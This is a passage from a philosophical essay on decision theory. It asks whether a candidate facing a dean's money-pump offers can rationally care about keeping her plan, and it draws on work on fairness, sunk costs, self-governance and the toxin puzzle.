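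Philip Pettit (1991) reaches a permissive view by a different argument. According to Mamou, Pettit thinks that decision theory describes people's attitudes to prospects, while people are moved by the properties of those prospects. John may want to go to the cinema tonight and also want not to disappoint his mother, who was hoping to spend the evening with him. Going to the cinema has a property he wants and one he doesn't, and listing prospects doesn't explain why he is torn. Pettit concludes that decision theory needs an account of when two outcomes are the same, and he would base this on the properties that matter to people, as we ordinarily understand them. If having kept her plan is one of the properties that move the candidate, "A, plan kept" and "A, no plan made" are different outcomes for her.

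| Rule or view | When "A, plan kept" and "A, no plan made" are different |
|---|---|
| Broome's principle of individuation | It can be rational to prefer one |
| Broome's requirement of indifference | Always, but she may have to be indifferent between them |
| Gustafsson's rule | Rationality does not require indifference between them |
| Dreier's view | She cares about the difference, and her imaginary comparisons bear this out |
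| Pettit's view | Having kept the plan is a property that moves her |

### The mother's coin

Mark Machina's best-known example makes it look as if a rational agent can care about parts of a decision tree she can no longer reach. A mother has one treat, which she can't divide, and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent between giving it to Abigail and giving it to Benjamin, but she would rather toss a coin than do either. Expected utility theory can't allow this if the outcomes record only who gets the treat. The toss would then be worth

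½ · u(Abigail) + ½ · u(Benjamin),

and since u(Abigail) = u(Benjamin), this is exactly what she would get by choosing a child herself.

The mother tosses the coin and it lands heads, so Abigail wins. The mother now prefers giving the treat to Abigail, although she was indifferent before the toss. If she considered only what could still happen, she would be in the same position as before the toss and would want to toss again. Machina concluded that the unreached part of the tree matters to her. Benjamin would have got the treat if the coin had landed tails, which is why she can now give it to Abigail.

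Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, since otherwise she would have no reason to toss a coin. If this preference is rational, then under his rule "Abigail gets the treat fairly" and "Abigail gets the treat unfairly" are different outcomes. He credits James Joyce (1999) with much the same reply. If a fair outcome has a utility of 1 and an unfair one 0, tossing the coin has a utility of 1 and choosing a child has a utility of 0. If the coin lands heads, the mother then chooses between giving Abigail the treat fairly and giving it to Benjamin unfairly, so she has an ordinary preference between two outcomes she can still reach.

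This makes the mother's preferences consistent with expected utility theory, but the unreached tails branch still matters because it is part of what makes the outcome fair. Beckmann (2005), in *Preferences, Counterfactuals and Maximisation*, points out that an outcome can be fair in this sense only if the toss could have turned out otherwise.

Verbeek (2001), in *Consequentialism, rationality and the relevant description of outcomes*, starts from the principle that instrumental rationality at least requires an agent to choose the actions with the best outcomes. He calls this consequentialism. Verbeek argues that this principle is incompatible with describing outcomes in terms of fairness, even though it may seem undemanding. In Beckmann's presentation, the argument uses a second version of the mother's problem. She can give the treat to Benjamin at once or toss the coin. If it lands heads,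 Abigail gets the treat automatically, but if it lands tails, the mother still decides which child gets it.

If we consider only who gets the treat, her plans here match her original options. She can toss the coin and honour the result, toss it and give Abigail the treat either way, or simply give it to Benjamin. Verbeek argues that she can't satisfy all of these principles:

- A plan is acceptable in a decision tree exactly when it would be acceptable in a single choice between complete plans.
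- What she does at a later point is acceptable exactly when it would be acceptable if the tree had started there.
- Outcomes are different exactly when they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one.

In a single choice, she would toss the coin and honour the result. But if the decision tree had started after the coin landed tails, she would have been indifferent between the children, so it would be acceptable to give Abigail the treat anyway. If she might do that, Benjamin never had a proper chance, so it is a mistake to call the outcome fair.

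Beckmann answers that the two versions are no longer equivalent once the outcomes record fairness. If the mother tosses the coin but would give Abigail the treat either way, the theorist has marked the outcome as fair after heads and unfair after tails. If she simply gives Abigail the treat, the outcome is unfair in both cases. The first principle therefore doesn't require her to treat these plans alike. He adds that in the version where she is free to overrule the toss, it isn't a fair lottery, so marking the outcomes as fair makes no sense.

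Beckmann's first point removes the contradiction, but his second seems too strict. Most parents could overrule a coin toss, and we don't usually call the toss unfair for that reason. Fairness seems to depend on whether the mother *would* have honoured the other result. If that is right, she can't tell whether Abigail got the treat fairly without knowing what she would have done if the coin had landed tails.

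Plan-keeping is easier to include in the description of an outcome than fairness is. Whether the candidate has reached "A, plan kept" depends on the plan she made and the offers she refused, not on what she would have done on a branch she never reached. So if the description may include fairness, there is no structural reason to exclude whether she kept her plan.

The question is then whether it is as reasonable to care about keeping a plan as about fairness. Gustafsson's conditional reply to Machina can also cover the candidate's case. If it is rational for her to prefer keeping her plan and having A to breaking it and having C, then under his rule these outcomes differ from A and C without a plan. He accepts that the mother's preference is rational but denies that the candidate's is, because he thinks a past decision does not in itself give her a reason to stick to it.

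An obvious difference between the two cases is that Benjamin has as good a claim to the treat as Abigail, and the toss gives him a chance of getting it. After he loses, it is still a good answer to his complaint that he had this chance. The candidate's plan gives nobody anything comparable. The mother would also go looking for a coin, whereas the candidate need not want to make plans just to keep them. But this second difference proves little, because people who care about keeping their promises don't usually make promises just to keep them either.

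Verbeek draws a different lesson from the example of the mother. He thinks his consequentialist principles exclude fairness, guilt, disappointment and regret from deliberation, so he rejects those principles as requirements of rationality. If he is right, a defender of steadfastness could also reject the principle that only what lies ahead matters, and would not need to count the plan as part of the outcome.

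### Who decides what it is rational to care about

Suppose a critic uses Gustafsson's rule to argue against the fine-grained approach as follows:

1. If rationality requires the candidate to be indifferent between two outcomes, they are the same.
2. Rationality requires her to be indifferent between "A, plan kept" and "A, no plan made".
3. So these are the same outcome.
4. So she can't rationally prefer one to the other.

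The conclusion only repeats the second premise. Someone who thinks it is reasonable to value keeping a plan will reject that premise, and the rule gives her no reason to accept it. Maurice's case shows how much depends on such prior judgments. Mamou takes Broome's principle to imply that Maurice's two ways of staying at home are the same outcome. Gustafsson uses a very similar rule but counts them as different, because he thinks one may care about being a coward.

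Gustafsson avoids this circle by giving separate reasons for thinking that plan-keeping is not worth caring about, then using the rule to work out what follows. But those reasons can't come from the money pump. If he said steadfastness is irrational because it lets people with circular preferences escape exploitation, he would be assuming that they shouldn't escape, which is what he needs to prove.

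A Humean would object to the whole procedure. David Hume wrote that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched does not offend against reason. Moderate Humeans, in Broome's sense, accept that preferences have to be consistent with one another, but deny that any single preference is irrational unless it rests on a false belief. On this view, decision theory can show that the candidate's preferences are inconsistent, but not that she shouldn't care about her plans.

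Broome (1993) argues in *Can a Humean be moderate?* that this position is unstable. As Mamou reconstructs the argument, a Humean cannot solve the emptiness problem. If she allows every redescription, transitivity no longer constrains what Broome calls practical preferences, which are preferences between options someone could actually choose between. If she restricts redescription, she has to say that rationality requires indifference between certain outcomes, and this rules out particular preferences. Broome concludes that she must "become extreme or cease to be a Humean". Gustafsson agrees with Broome and acknowledges that restricting what people may care about departs from a purely formal decision theory.

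Mamou thinks Broome has overlooked an option for Humeans. Standard decision theory already assumes that the description of a decision problem captures everything relevant to the agent, so a bad description is a mistake about what matters to her. We need a theory of which descriptions are right, but Mamou thinks it should be separate from decision theory. A Humean can therefore refuse to count "A, when the alternative was B" and "A, when the alternative was C" as different outcomes on the grounds that this agent doesn't care about the difference, without claiming that nobody could.

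This seems to be a good defence of moderate Humeanism. Broome is right that a Humean must accept that any pattern of choices could be rational for *someone*. It doesn't follow that every pattern is rational for this candidate, whose other preferences may not fit the redescription. But the defence creates a problem for Gustafsson, who wants to show that circular preferences are irrational for everyone. On the Humean view, someone who really cares what the alternatives were can redescribe her outcomes and escape his argument.

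Baccelli and Mongin (2021) argue in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* that even a reasonable redescription can make a condition on choice trivial. In another of Sen's examples, someone chooses a piece of cake before another person does, and always politely takes the second-largest. She takes the middle piece when there are three, but the smallest when the largest has gone. This violates the condition that an option chosen from a larger set should still be chosen from a smaller set that contains it. If we also describe what each choice leaves for the other person, taking the smallest of three pieces is a different option from taking the smaller of two. The two sets then have no option in common, so the condition holds trivially.

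Baccelli and Mongin don't think rules like Broome's solve this problem. They propose developing each redescription with the tools of decision theory to see whether it helps. When they do this for the Allais paradox, using theories of regret and disappointment, they can either keep the axiom that the paradox threatens or reproduce the choices that violated it, but not both. Wolfgang Schwarz, commenting on their paper, is inclined to keep the expected utility rule and restrict the utility function instead. The fixed bonus for keeping to a plan is a simple restriction of this kind, and it has consequences, since it left the plan to gamble in the Allais case unexplained.

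The outcomes that record whether the candidate kept her plan also pass a basic test of this kind. The same outcomes can appear in many different choices, so transitivity still rules out some preferences among them. Suppose the candidate knows she will keep whatever plan she makes, and the dean lets her choose between two plans at a time. Her preferences among the kept plans still form a cycle. To remove the cycle, a theorist would also have to record which plan she turned down, and neither her concern for pay and prestige nor her steadfastness gives her a reason to care about that.

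## Whether it is rational to care about having kept a plan

The fine-grained approach works only if the candidate still cares about her plan when the dean makes his last offer. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about either a plan or avoiding exploitation for its own sake. If he is right, his rule for individuating outcomes removes the distinctions that protect her from the dean.

### A plan that has done its work

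Suppose again that the candidate planned to refuse every offer in the Upfront Money Pump. She has turned down A− and B, and the dean now offers her C for A. Gustafsson's argument against caring about the plan runs as follows:

1. She made the plan to avoid paying the dean. At the last offer he can no longer get her money, so her reasons for making the plan no longer apply.
2. The bare fact that she made the plan is not a reason to keep it.
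3. Leaving the plan aside, she prefers choosing C to choosing A, and she already preferred this when she made the plan.
4. So she has no reason to prefer A with the plan kept to C with the plan broken, and it is irrational for her to care about the plan for its own sake.

The first premise is true of the dean's tree, where the candidate has no further offers ahead of her, but many plans still have a point when the time comes to act on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, a man attached to an electric device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he can move up one setting and collect $10,000, but he can never permanently go back. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, though the highest ones are excruciating. Suppose he plans to stop at setting 15. When he gets there he prefers 16, but he still has his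 original reason for stopping, because hundreds of steps lie ahead and he will face the same temptation at each.

For the second premise, Gustafsson cites Broome's 1992 review of McClennen's book. Michael Bratman had made a similar point in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). If deciding to do something always created a reason to do it, anyone could give herself a reason to do something foolish just by deciding to.

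Even if a decision doesn't change our reasons, it might still change what it is rational for us to do. Cullity (2008), in *Decisions, Reasons and Rationality*, treats these two possible effects as separate questions and sees good grounds for answering them differently. A woman who intends to catch the nine o'clock train but stays in bed, without having changed her mind, seems irrational even if her decision gave her no new reason to travel. But she could also avoid this inconsistency by giving up the intention, and the candidate can do the same when she accepts C.

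The chapter *Rational Self-Commitment* illustrates a related difficulty with the example of a man called Ulysses, who has to pass a bar on his way home, where his friends will invite him in. If he can easily decline, he had no need to decide beforehand to refuse. If he predicts that he will give in, it is hard to see how the decision alone could get him home. The candidate is in the second position. She made her plan because she expected to accept C without it.

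The last step is the weakest. Even if the candidate has no reason to care about her plan, it doesn't follow that caring about it is irrational. Someone may like to finish every crossword she starts, and most people would call her rational without asking her to justify this. Gustafsson therefore also needs the premise that it is irrational to care about something for its own sake when one has no reason to.

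### The lost chance as a sunk cost

A sunk cost is a cost that one can no longer recover. Gustafsson uses this idea against the anti-exploitation preference, starting with the Standard Money Pump. The candidate has swapped A for C and C for B, and the dean offers her A−:

1. Accepting A− counts as exploitation only because she could have kept A by refusing the first swap.
2. She can't get A for free now, whatever she does, so the loss of that opportunity is a sunk cost.
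3. It is irrational to care about a sunk cost for its own sake.
4. So it is irrational for her to prefer B to A− on the grounds that accepting A− would complete the exploitation.

This may seem to undermine the money-pump argument, because if she shouldn't mind paying at the last offer, it is unclear what was wrong with paying. Gustafsson answers that it is irrational to pay for something one could keep for free, but not necessarily irrational to pay for it once one can no longer have it for free. So the candidate's whole sequence of choices is at fault, even if her last choice is reasonable on its own.

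He also considers an objection based on the Upfront Money Pump. When the dean first asks for $20, the candidate still holds A and has lost nothing. If she refuses because she minds exploitation, she isn't giving weight to a sunk cost.

Gustafsson replies that the agent should look ahead. Her anti-exploitation preference doesn't affect her later choices in this tree, so her first choice is in effect between A− and B. She already knows she won't end up with A if she chooses rationally, so Gustafsson thinks she should regard giving up A as a cost that *will* be sunk.

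This reply is less convincing than the original argument. A cost is ordinarily sunk when the agent can't avoid it, but the candidate could still keep A by refusing three times. Gustafsson relies on this, because his principle against exploitation applies only if walking away with A is one of her available plans. He accuses her of paying for what she could have kept, yet treats A as effectively lost when she tries to avoid paying.

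He could defend this by distinguishing what she is able to do from what she can expect to do. A man who knows he will never use a gym membership shouldn't count the exercise as a benefit of buying one, even though he could go every day. This seems right as advice about a single choice, but it doesn't show that the candidate is wrong to mind that her own later choices will prevent her from getting A. A stronger complaint about her preference is that it leaves her with B, which she likes less than A−.

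### Replies from Nozick and Kelly

In *Nozick on Sunk Costs* (1996), David Ramsay Steele (not Katie Steele, who objects to second-order preferences) traces the usual advice about sunk costs to the economic theory of opportunity cost. On this theory, the cost of an option is what one gives up by choosing it. Money that someone spent last week is gone whichever option she chooses today, so it isn't part of the cost of any of them.

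In a standard example, which Doody (2020) uses in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, you bought a $100 opera ticket two weeks ago, but on the evening itself you would rather stay at home. You would stay at home if you had found the ticket in the street, but because you paid for it, you feel you should go. Doody says you honour sunk costs when you choose one option but, all else equal, would have chosen the other if you hadn't sunk the costs. He notes that this appears to violate separability.

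The candidate shows the same pattern, since she refuses C but would have accepted it if she had made no plan. But a plan is not a cost, and a comment in the discussion of Crooked Timber's *Sunk Costs* (2004) distinguishes sticking to a course of action through a decision tree from reasoning about sunk costs at the later stages. It suggests that many philosophers sometimes recommend sticking to the course of action, but few recommend reasoning about sunk costs. Doody's examples also separate the two. You might buy the ticket only to have the option of going, and you could still feel some pressure to use it even though you had no plan to go.

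Robert Nozick defended honouring sunk costs in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), partly because the tendency can be useful. As an essay from the Prindle Institute (2022) explains, someone who knows that she honours sunk costs can buy a concert ticket on Friday to make it more likely that she will go on Saturday. She can also show the ticket to a friend who doubts she will turn up. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) reports Nozick's further point that people who follow through on what they start will be more careful about what they start. He thought we might be unwise to take a pill that stopped us from ever honouring sunk costs.

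David Ramsay Steele argues that Nozick's criticisms leave the economists' doctrine unharmed. On this point the economists can answer well that buying the ticket on Friday is sensible because of its effect on Saturday, and that a reputation for reliability brings future benefits. Neither of these reasons requires anyone to care about the past for its own sake. The woman had a reason on Friday to make herself likely to go, but when Saturday comes, that is not by itself a reason to go.

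Nozick also thought that an act can have symbolic value, because it can stand for something beyond its effects whose value counts in the act's favour. A dieter may see one biscuit as standing for a lifetime of giving in. The candidate might see turning down C as standing for being someone who sticks to her decisions. This is a better reply to Gustafsson, because the value belongs to an act she can still choose rather than to something she has lost. But turning down C has this value for her only if she already wants to be steadfast. If she doesn't, she can just as well see accepting C as a sign of good sense.

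Thomas Kelly's article *Sunk Costs, Rationality, and Acting for the Sake of the Past* (2004) offers a different defence. When other people have made sacrifices for a valuable project but can't complete it themselves, we can finish it and so prevent their efforts from having been in vain, which Kelly calls redeeming them. The blog post *Sunk Cost Fallacy* (2020) explains why this matters even to someone who can predict the future perfectly. If option B has slightly better consequences than option A, but only A redeems someone's efforts, she may reasonably choose A. To know that A would do so, she has to know what others have already put in.

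Kelly argues that his opponents face a dilemma over what "honouring sunk costs" means. If the term includes acting on a wish to redeem past efforts, honouring sunk costs isn't always irrational. If it excludes anyone who independently prefers to finish what they or others have begun, many standard examples no longer count, including the argument that the United States should have stayed in Vietnam for the sake of the soldiers who had already died. One may still think that argument terrible because it puts redeeming lost lives above saving others, but that is an objection to the values behind it, not evidence of a fallacy about costs.

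Redemption gives the candidate little reason to refuse the last offer in the Upfront Money Pump. She had to turn down A− and B to be offered C, which she prefers to A, so accepting C would not make those refusals pointless. Redemption gives her slightly more reason to refuse the last offer in the Standard Money Pump. If she takes A−, her two earlier swaps will have brought her back to the contract she started with, minus $20. If she refuses, they will at least have got her the associate professorship, although she never preferred it to the contract she gave up.

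Kelly also has a more general reply to Gustafsson, which the blog post quotes: "no particular preference can be intrinsically irrational." Kelly doubts that preferences for redemption would be among the exceptions if there were any. On this Humean view, which Gustafsson rejects, the candidate needs no reason to care about her plan.

### Making the past worth something

Kauppinen (2020), in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, takes a position between the two sides. He agrees with the economists that honouring sunk costs is irrational, but he defines a past investment as a sunk cost only when nothing you do now or later can noticeably change its value for you. If you paid $120 to see one band and someone then gives you a ticket to see a band you like more, you should go to the second concert, because using the first ticket wouldn't make it a better purchase.

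Other past investments can still gain or lose value. In one of Kauppinen's examples, a biologist has spent nine years campaigning successfully against a company's genetically modified corn, which harms cattle. The company offers her a well-funded laboratory, but if she accepts, she will have to give up her advocacy and the company will quickly reverse what she achieved. Kauppinen thinks she has a self-interested reason to refuse, even if a pill could make her forget the campaign. Later events can change the significance of earlier ones, as when events after 1618 made that year the beginning of the Thirty Years War. He thinks our past goes better for us when it contributes to our success as agents who pursue long-term aims.

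By this test, the candidate has nothing more to gain from her plan at the last offer. She made it to avoid paying the dean, and it has succeeded whether or not she now takes C. If she had planned to keep A because she wanted a certain kind of career, accepting C might spoil something she had worked for. But then the career would be her reason to refuse C, and she would have that reason even without the plan.

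Doody's own defence depends on how people look to others and to themselves. You suffer what he calls diachronic misfortune when your choices lead to an outcome you consider worse than one you could have reached by choosing differently. If you buy the opera ticket and stay at home, anyone can see that you would have been better off keeping the $100. If you go, you can still tell a plausible story that you wanted to go all along. Doody thinks we feel pressure to honour sunk costs when doing so lets us hide a misfortune. But nobody wears a rented raincoat on a sunny camping trip to justify the rental, because everyone can see that it isn't raining. He argues that creatures who depend on one another to cooperate can reasonably come to care deeply about such stories.

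This fits the anti-exploitation preference quite well. If the candidate accepts A− at the end of the Standard Money Pump, she plainly has the same contract as before and less money. If she keeps B, other people may think she wanted it, though the dean knows her preferences and won't be fooled. At the last offer in the Upfront Money Pump, she can tell a respectable story whichever option she takes, so Doody's account gives her no reason to refuse C. In fact, she suffers diachronic misfortune wherever she ends up in that tree, because she could always have had a contract she prefers to the one she gets.

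Even in the Standard Money Pump, Doody gives the agent a reason to avoid looking foolish, but not a reason to care for its own sake about what she could have had. He sees the danger of a bait-and-switch here, since imagining a large reward for poking oneself in the eye doesn't show that doing so is rational. But if people have come to care about the story itself, this concern can still belong in a description of their outcomes.

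### Bratman on self-governance

Bratman argues that plans matter because human attention is limited. We can't work out everything at the moment of action, so we settle some questions early and build further decisions on them. A traveller who reconsidered her destination every morning couldn't book hotels in advance. This argument supports a habit of leaving settled questions alone, but like Holton's account of resolutions, it gives the candidate little help once the dean has reopened the question.

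*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* credits Bratman with the name "the standard view" for the idea that an act's instrumental rationality depends on how well it serves the preferences the agent has when she acts. The chapter suggests that denying this view lets the "dead hand of the past" move us. But Bratman did not conclude that people should always give in to temptation. In the late 1990s he proposed that an agent should also ask how she will see the matter when the plan is over. A dieter has a reason to refuse dessert if she expects to be glad that she refused and to regret giving in. The candidate fails this test because, if she refuses C, she will end up with A and still prefer C.

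In later essays, collected in *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* (2018), Bratman asked what it takes for a person to govern her own life over time. Her intentions must fit together from one day to the next, so that her conduct is more than a series of separately reasonable acts. If governing her life over time is one of her ends, following through on a plan can matter to her now, even when her other present concerns favour dropping it. This answers the worry about the dead hand, because she still has that end.

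Bratman's later view is perhaps the best support for the kind of preference the fine-grained approach needs. It also places that preference among the agent's present concerns, where critics of the second-order approach say it belongs. But governing one's own life doesn't require keeping every plan. A woman who takes an umbrella because of a bad forecast and puts it down when the sky clears is still governing herself. Dropping a plan that has served its purpose looks much the same, so accepting C probably wouldn't make the candidate any less self-governing.

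Self-governance may matter more when the agent has no preference either way. In an example of Broome's that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, God orders Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac, and neither obeying nor disobeying is better. Abraham sets out for the mountain. If he turns back at its foot, he will be worse off than if he had never left, because he has badly damaged the trust between father and son. Because neither option is better, a wish to act coherently over time could decide the matter without opposing any of his preferences, though this would not show that he chose a good plan. By contrast, the candidate's wish would have to outweigh her preference for C.

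### Promises, resolutions and the candidate's plan

People often speak of keeping a promise to themselves, which makes a plan sound as binding as a promise to someone else. Suppose a man promises to help a friend move house. On the day, he would rather stay in bed, and the friend could manage without him. He still has a reason to go, whether or not he benefits from having promised, because the friend has a claim on his help that only the friend can waive.

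A resolution made to oneself lacks this feature. Hobbes argued that someone who can bind can also release, so a person bound only to himself is not bound at all. If a smoker resolves to quit and later releases himself, nobody else can object that he had promised them. He usually still has good reason to keep his resolution, because the next cigarette is bad for him. The resolution may help him act on that reason, and he may feel proud of keeping it, but he had the same reason before he resolved to quit.

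Kauppinen discusses the philosopher Dale Dorsey's attempt to find something more like a promise within one life. Dorsey argues that if I expect my future self to cooperate with my present projects, I owe the same cooperation to my past self. Kauppinen replies with a dilemma. If my past self is like another person, the argument doesn't show that self-interest or rationality requires me to help him. If my past self and I are one agent who lives through time, there is no second party to repay, and we can ask directly what makes that agent's life go well.

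The candidate's plan has neither of the supports found in the other two cases:

| | Can someone else insist on it? | Do the original reasons still apply? | Is there a reason independent of the plan's benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A promise to a friend | Yes | Sometimes | Yes, the friend's claim |
| A resolution to stop smoking | No | Usually | Not from the resolution alone |
| A plan made only to avoid exploitation | No | Not at the last offer | None, unless she values keeping plans |

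Before she sees the dean, she could try to turn her plan into a promise by giving a colleague her word that she will come back with contract A. She would then have a new reason to refuse C at the last offer. But a sensible colleague who knew that she had promised only to avoid wasting $20 would release her once the money was safe. If she foresaw this, the promise would no longer help her at the start. She would need a colleague who wanted her to have the full professorship, or who was unusually strict about promises.

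### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, published in 1983, isolates the problem with the candidate's plan. A billionaire will pay you $1 million if at midnight tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He can reliably check your intention, and if you have it, the money will be in your bank account before the time comes to drink. You keep the money whether or not you drink. You may not arrange an outside incentive to drink, such as a bet with a friend that you will.

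Almost everyone would accept a day's illness for $1 million. But tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking can't change that, so you will have no reason to make yourself ill. If you know this tonight, it is hard to see how you can intend to drink. You can tell yourself that you will, but you don't expect to do it.

The Upfront Money Pump has the same structure:

| | Toxin puzzle | Upfront Money Pump |
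|---|---|---|
| She intends to follow through and does | $1 million and a day's illness | Contract A |
| She intends to follow through but doesn't | $1 million and no illness | Contract C |
| She can't form the intention | Nothing | Contract A− |

In both problems, the agent would most like to form the intention and then not act on it, assuming again that the candidate prefers C to A−. Forming it and following through comes second, and being unable to form it comes last. The problems differ because the billionaire checks what the agent intends, while the dean makes the same offers whatever the candidate intends. The candidate's intention helps her only because she relies on it to predict what she will do.

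By Gauthier's test, you should drink the toxin, because you will be better off than if you had never formed the intention. *McClennen on Resolute Choice* suggests a similar argument for keeping resolves in general. Piper says there that the agent has to remember how her two present options compare with a third that her plan let her avoid. But the drinker can remember that she might have had no money and still see that drinking the toxin won't add to what she has.

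The puzzle shows that a reason to have a preference need not be a reason to value what is preferred. The million dollars gives you a reason to be someone who does what she intended, but it doesn't show that there is anything good about doing what you intended once the money is in the bank. If the billionaire instead offered $1 million to anyone who liked her coffee lukewarm, we would all have a reason to want to like it that way, but the offer wouldn't show that lukewarm coffee is any better. Similarly, the $20 that steadfastness saves the candidate is a reason to want to be steadfast, but not a reason to value having kept the plan.

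### Wanting to care about plans

The candidate can want to be a person who cares about keeping her plans, which is a second-order preference in the strict sense. This wish is about her preferences and, unlike a preference for steadfastness, doesn't directly favour refusing C. It also differs from a wish that she preferred A to C, because if it came true, she would rank the contracts exactly as before and would also mind breaking a plan. On the way to the dean's office, she has a good reason for the wish because the benefits of steadfastness still lie ahead, and Gustafsson's arguments don't affect this reason.

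Wanting to care about having kept her plan is not enough to make her care. If she reaches the last offer without actually caring, she prefers C overall and should take it. But she would have foreseen this and paid the dean at the start, so she would never have reached that offer.

The candidate could try to acquire the preference beforehand. In one version of Doody's opera example, you find opera boring but want to become someone who appreciates it and wants to go. You buy a ticket, hoping that having paid will make you go and that going will give you the taste. She might train herself similarly by keeping small plans when little depends on them. She may need little training, since *Rationalising the Past: A Taste for Consistency* describes a large psychological literature on people who change their present behaviour to make their earlier choices look right.

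If the training works, she arrives at the dean's office with a first-order preference for keeping plans, and the description of her outcomes should include whether she kept her plan. If she had to start the training in the dean's office, it would be an additional option, and Gustafsson could attach a cost to it, as he does to revising preferences.

She might also treat the dean's last offer as part of her training and refuse C to strengthen the habit. Gustafsson could accept this reason, because it is forward-looking. But it would be only as strong as the future benefits of the habit. If she expects never to meet another dean, and her other plans have enough support of their own, the reason may not outweigh her preference for C. Similarly, practice gives you no reason to drink in a toxin puzzle that you will face only once.

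The training therefore has to make the candidate care about keeping her plans for its own sake, even though she first wished to do so for the benefits. If she values keeping plans only for the benefits, she will stop valuing it at the last offer, when she already has those benefits.

That still doesn't settle whether her new preference is rational, since it can be rational to make oneself irrational. Derek Parfit, developing an idea of Thomas Schelling's, imagined a robber who threatens a man's family to make him open his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. It is rational for him to take the drug, even though he then acts irrationally. Gustafsson could say the same about a candidate who has trained herself to be steadfast.

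The comparison with the drugged man is not quite fair to the steadfast candidate. He acts against things he cares about, such as his family's safety, whereas she knows what she is giving up and would rather give it up than break her plan. She resembles someone who learned to enjoy finishing crosswords because a doctor told her it would keep her mind active, and who goes on finishing them after the doctor admits he was wrong. If we don't ask that person to give up her hobby, we need a special reason to ask the candidate to give up her preference for keeping plans. The most obvious reason is that each time she keeps a plan like this, she turns down a contract she would otherwise have been willing to pay for.

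## What the finer outcomes protect against, and what they cost

Suppose the candidate cares about keeping her plan to refuse every offer in the Upfront Money Pump. She leaves the dean's office with contract A and all her money. A critic can say that the money-pump argument has succeeded, because she escaped only by having different preferences from the person the dean could exploit. A defender can say that it has failed, because her ranking of the contracts is still circular and the dean got nothing.

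### Two meanings of "her preferences"

The critic uses "her preferences" to mean the candidate's overall ranking, in which outcomes record whether she kept her plan. The dean can get the candidate's money only if she would take C at the last offer, and she would not, because she prefers (A, kept) to (C, broken). The critic can borrow Gustafsson's remark about agents who revise their preferences to escape exploitation: "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments." The defender means the candidate's ranking of the contracts, which is how she would choose between any two of them if she had no plan, and that ranking has not changed.

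Both descriptions are accurate, so the dispute depends on what the argument was meant to prove, namely that circular overall preferences are irrational. The candidate still has such preferences, because she ranks the contracts in a circle whenever she has no plan. The critic therefore can't claim that she now satisfies the axioms.

But the defender hasn't defeated Gustafsson's argument yet either. The argument succeeds if the candidate's preferences force her to choose irrationally in even one possible situation, and the defender has shown only that the dean's tree isn't one. She would still have to show that, in every possible tree, the candidate has a suitable plan and is attached enough to it.

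Her escape does weaken one of Gustafsson's replies. Some philosophers object that the candidate can't secure A at the start, because she can't make her later self refuse C. Gustafsson answers that the circular structure of her preferences prevents this. But a steadfast candidate with the same circular ranking of the contracts can secure A, so the obstacle was the circular ranking combined with a lack of concern for keeping to her plan.

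### How much steadfastness she needs

Suppose the candidate would pay at most $500 to swap A for C, and keeping her plan is worth $400 to her. At the last offer, C is worth $100 more to her even after counting the broken plan, so she would break it. She foresees this when the dean offers B. Both B and C would break her plan, so her steadfastness doesn't favour either, and she would take B. At the start, she is therefore choosing between A− and B. Both of these break her plan too, so she pays the $20.

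If keeping her plan is worth $600 to her, she refuses C by a margin of $100, so she also refuses at the earlier steps. If it is worth less than $500, the dean can charge her as much in this tree as if it were worth nothing to her.

Even $600 may not be enough if the dean can change his offers. Suppose she would also pay up to $200 to swap C for B and up to $200 to swap B for A, and that extra money simply adds to these comparisons. The dean now promises a $150 bonus with contract C:

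1. At the last offer, swapping A for C would be worth $650 to her, which is more than her plan is worth, so she would accept.
2. She still prefers B to C with the bonus, by $50, so she would take B when he offered it.
3. She prefers A− to B, so she pays him $20 at the start.

The dean never has to pay the bonus, because she never reaches the offer that includes it.

He can also promise a bonus with B. She must still prefer A− to B, so B's bonus has to be less than $180. She must also prefer B to C, so C's bonus can exceed B's by almost $200 and come to almost $380. Swapping A for C is then worth almost $880 to her. To be safe from all such promises, she must value keeping her plan at

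$500 + $200 + $200 − $20 = $880

or more. This is what she would pay for the three swaps in her circle, minus the dean's charge.

A finite preference for steadfastness therefore protects her only from circles up to a certain size, and it also affects her choices when nobody is trying to exploit her. If the preference is worth $880 to her, she would turn down C with a genuine bonus of $379. This is no loss by her own overall ranking, since she would rather keep her plan. But she made the plan to save $20, and it now leads her to refuse something that would otherwise be worth $879 to her.

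### Absolute priority and small risks

The candidate could avoid setting a figure by putting her plan above any sum of money, so that no bonus would tempt her. But then any increase in her chance of keeping the plan, however small, would also outweigh any sum, which violates continuity.

A coin toss can't break her plan, but she may be unsure of her own resolve. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance she will lose her nerve and sign contract C. For $20, a colleague will come along and make sure she doesn't. If keeping her plan is worth $600 to her, signing C would leave her $100 worse off overall, so removing the risk is worth only a hundredth of a cent and she goes alone. If keeping her plan has absolute priority, she pays the $20, and would do so even if the risk were one in a billion.

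This is the Lexi-Pessimist Pump again. In the reverse case, the Lexi-Optimist Pump, an agent pays a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small chance of something she ranks above everything else. If the candidate were almost certain to break her plan, she would pay $20 for a one-in-a-billion chance of keeping it.

Gustafsson objects to both payments on the same principle. Suppose someone can either keep what she has for free or pay a fixed amount and almost certainly end up with what she had, minus the payment. Under this principle, she is irrational if she would pay no matter how close to certain that loss is. He calls the resulting case for continuity only "almost a money-pump argument" and accepts that this principle may be less plausible than the one against ordinary exploitation, but he still finds it compelling. Some agents who violate only continuity are safe from every scheme that would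 guarantee them a loss.

A defender might reply that keeping a plan is infinitely more valuable than money, so $20 is a reasonable price. Gustafsson answers that the agent should then be willing to pay any finite sum, which he thinks is fanatical. The candidate would give her colleague her whole first-year salary of $5,000 to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. Some people might accept this where lives are at stake, but it is hard to take seriously when the plan is about which contract to sign.

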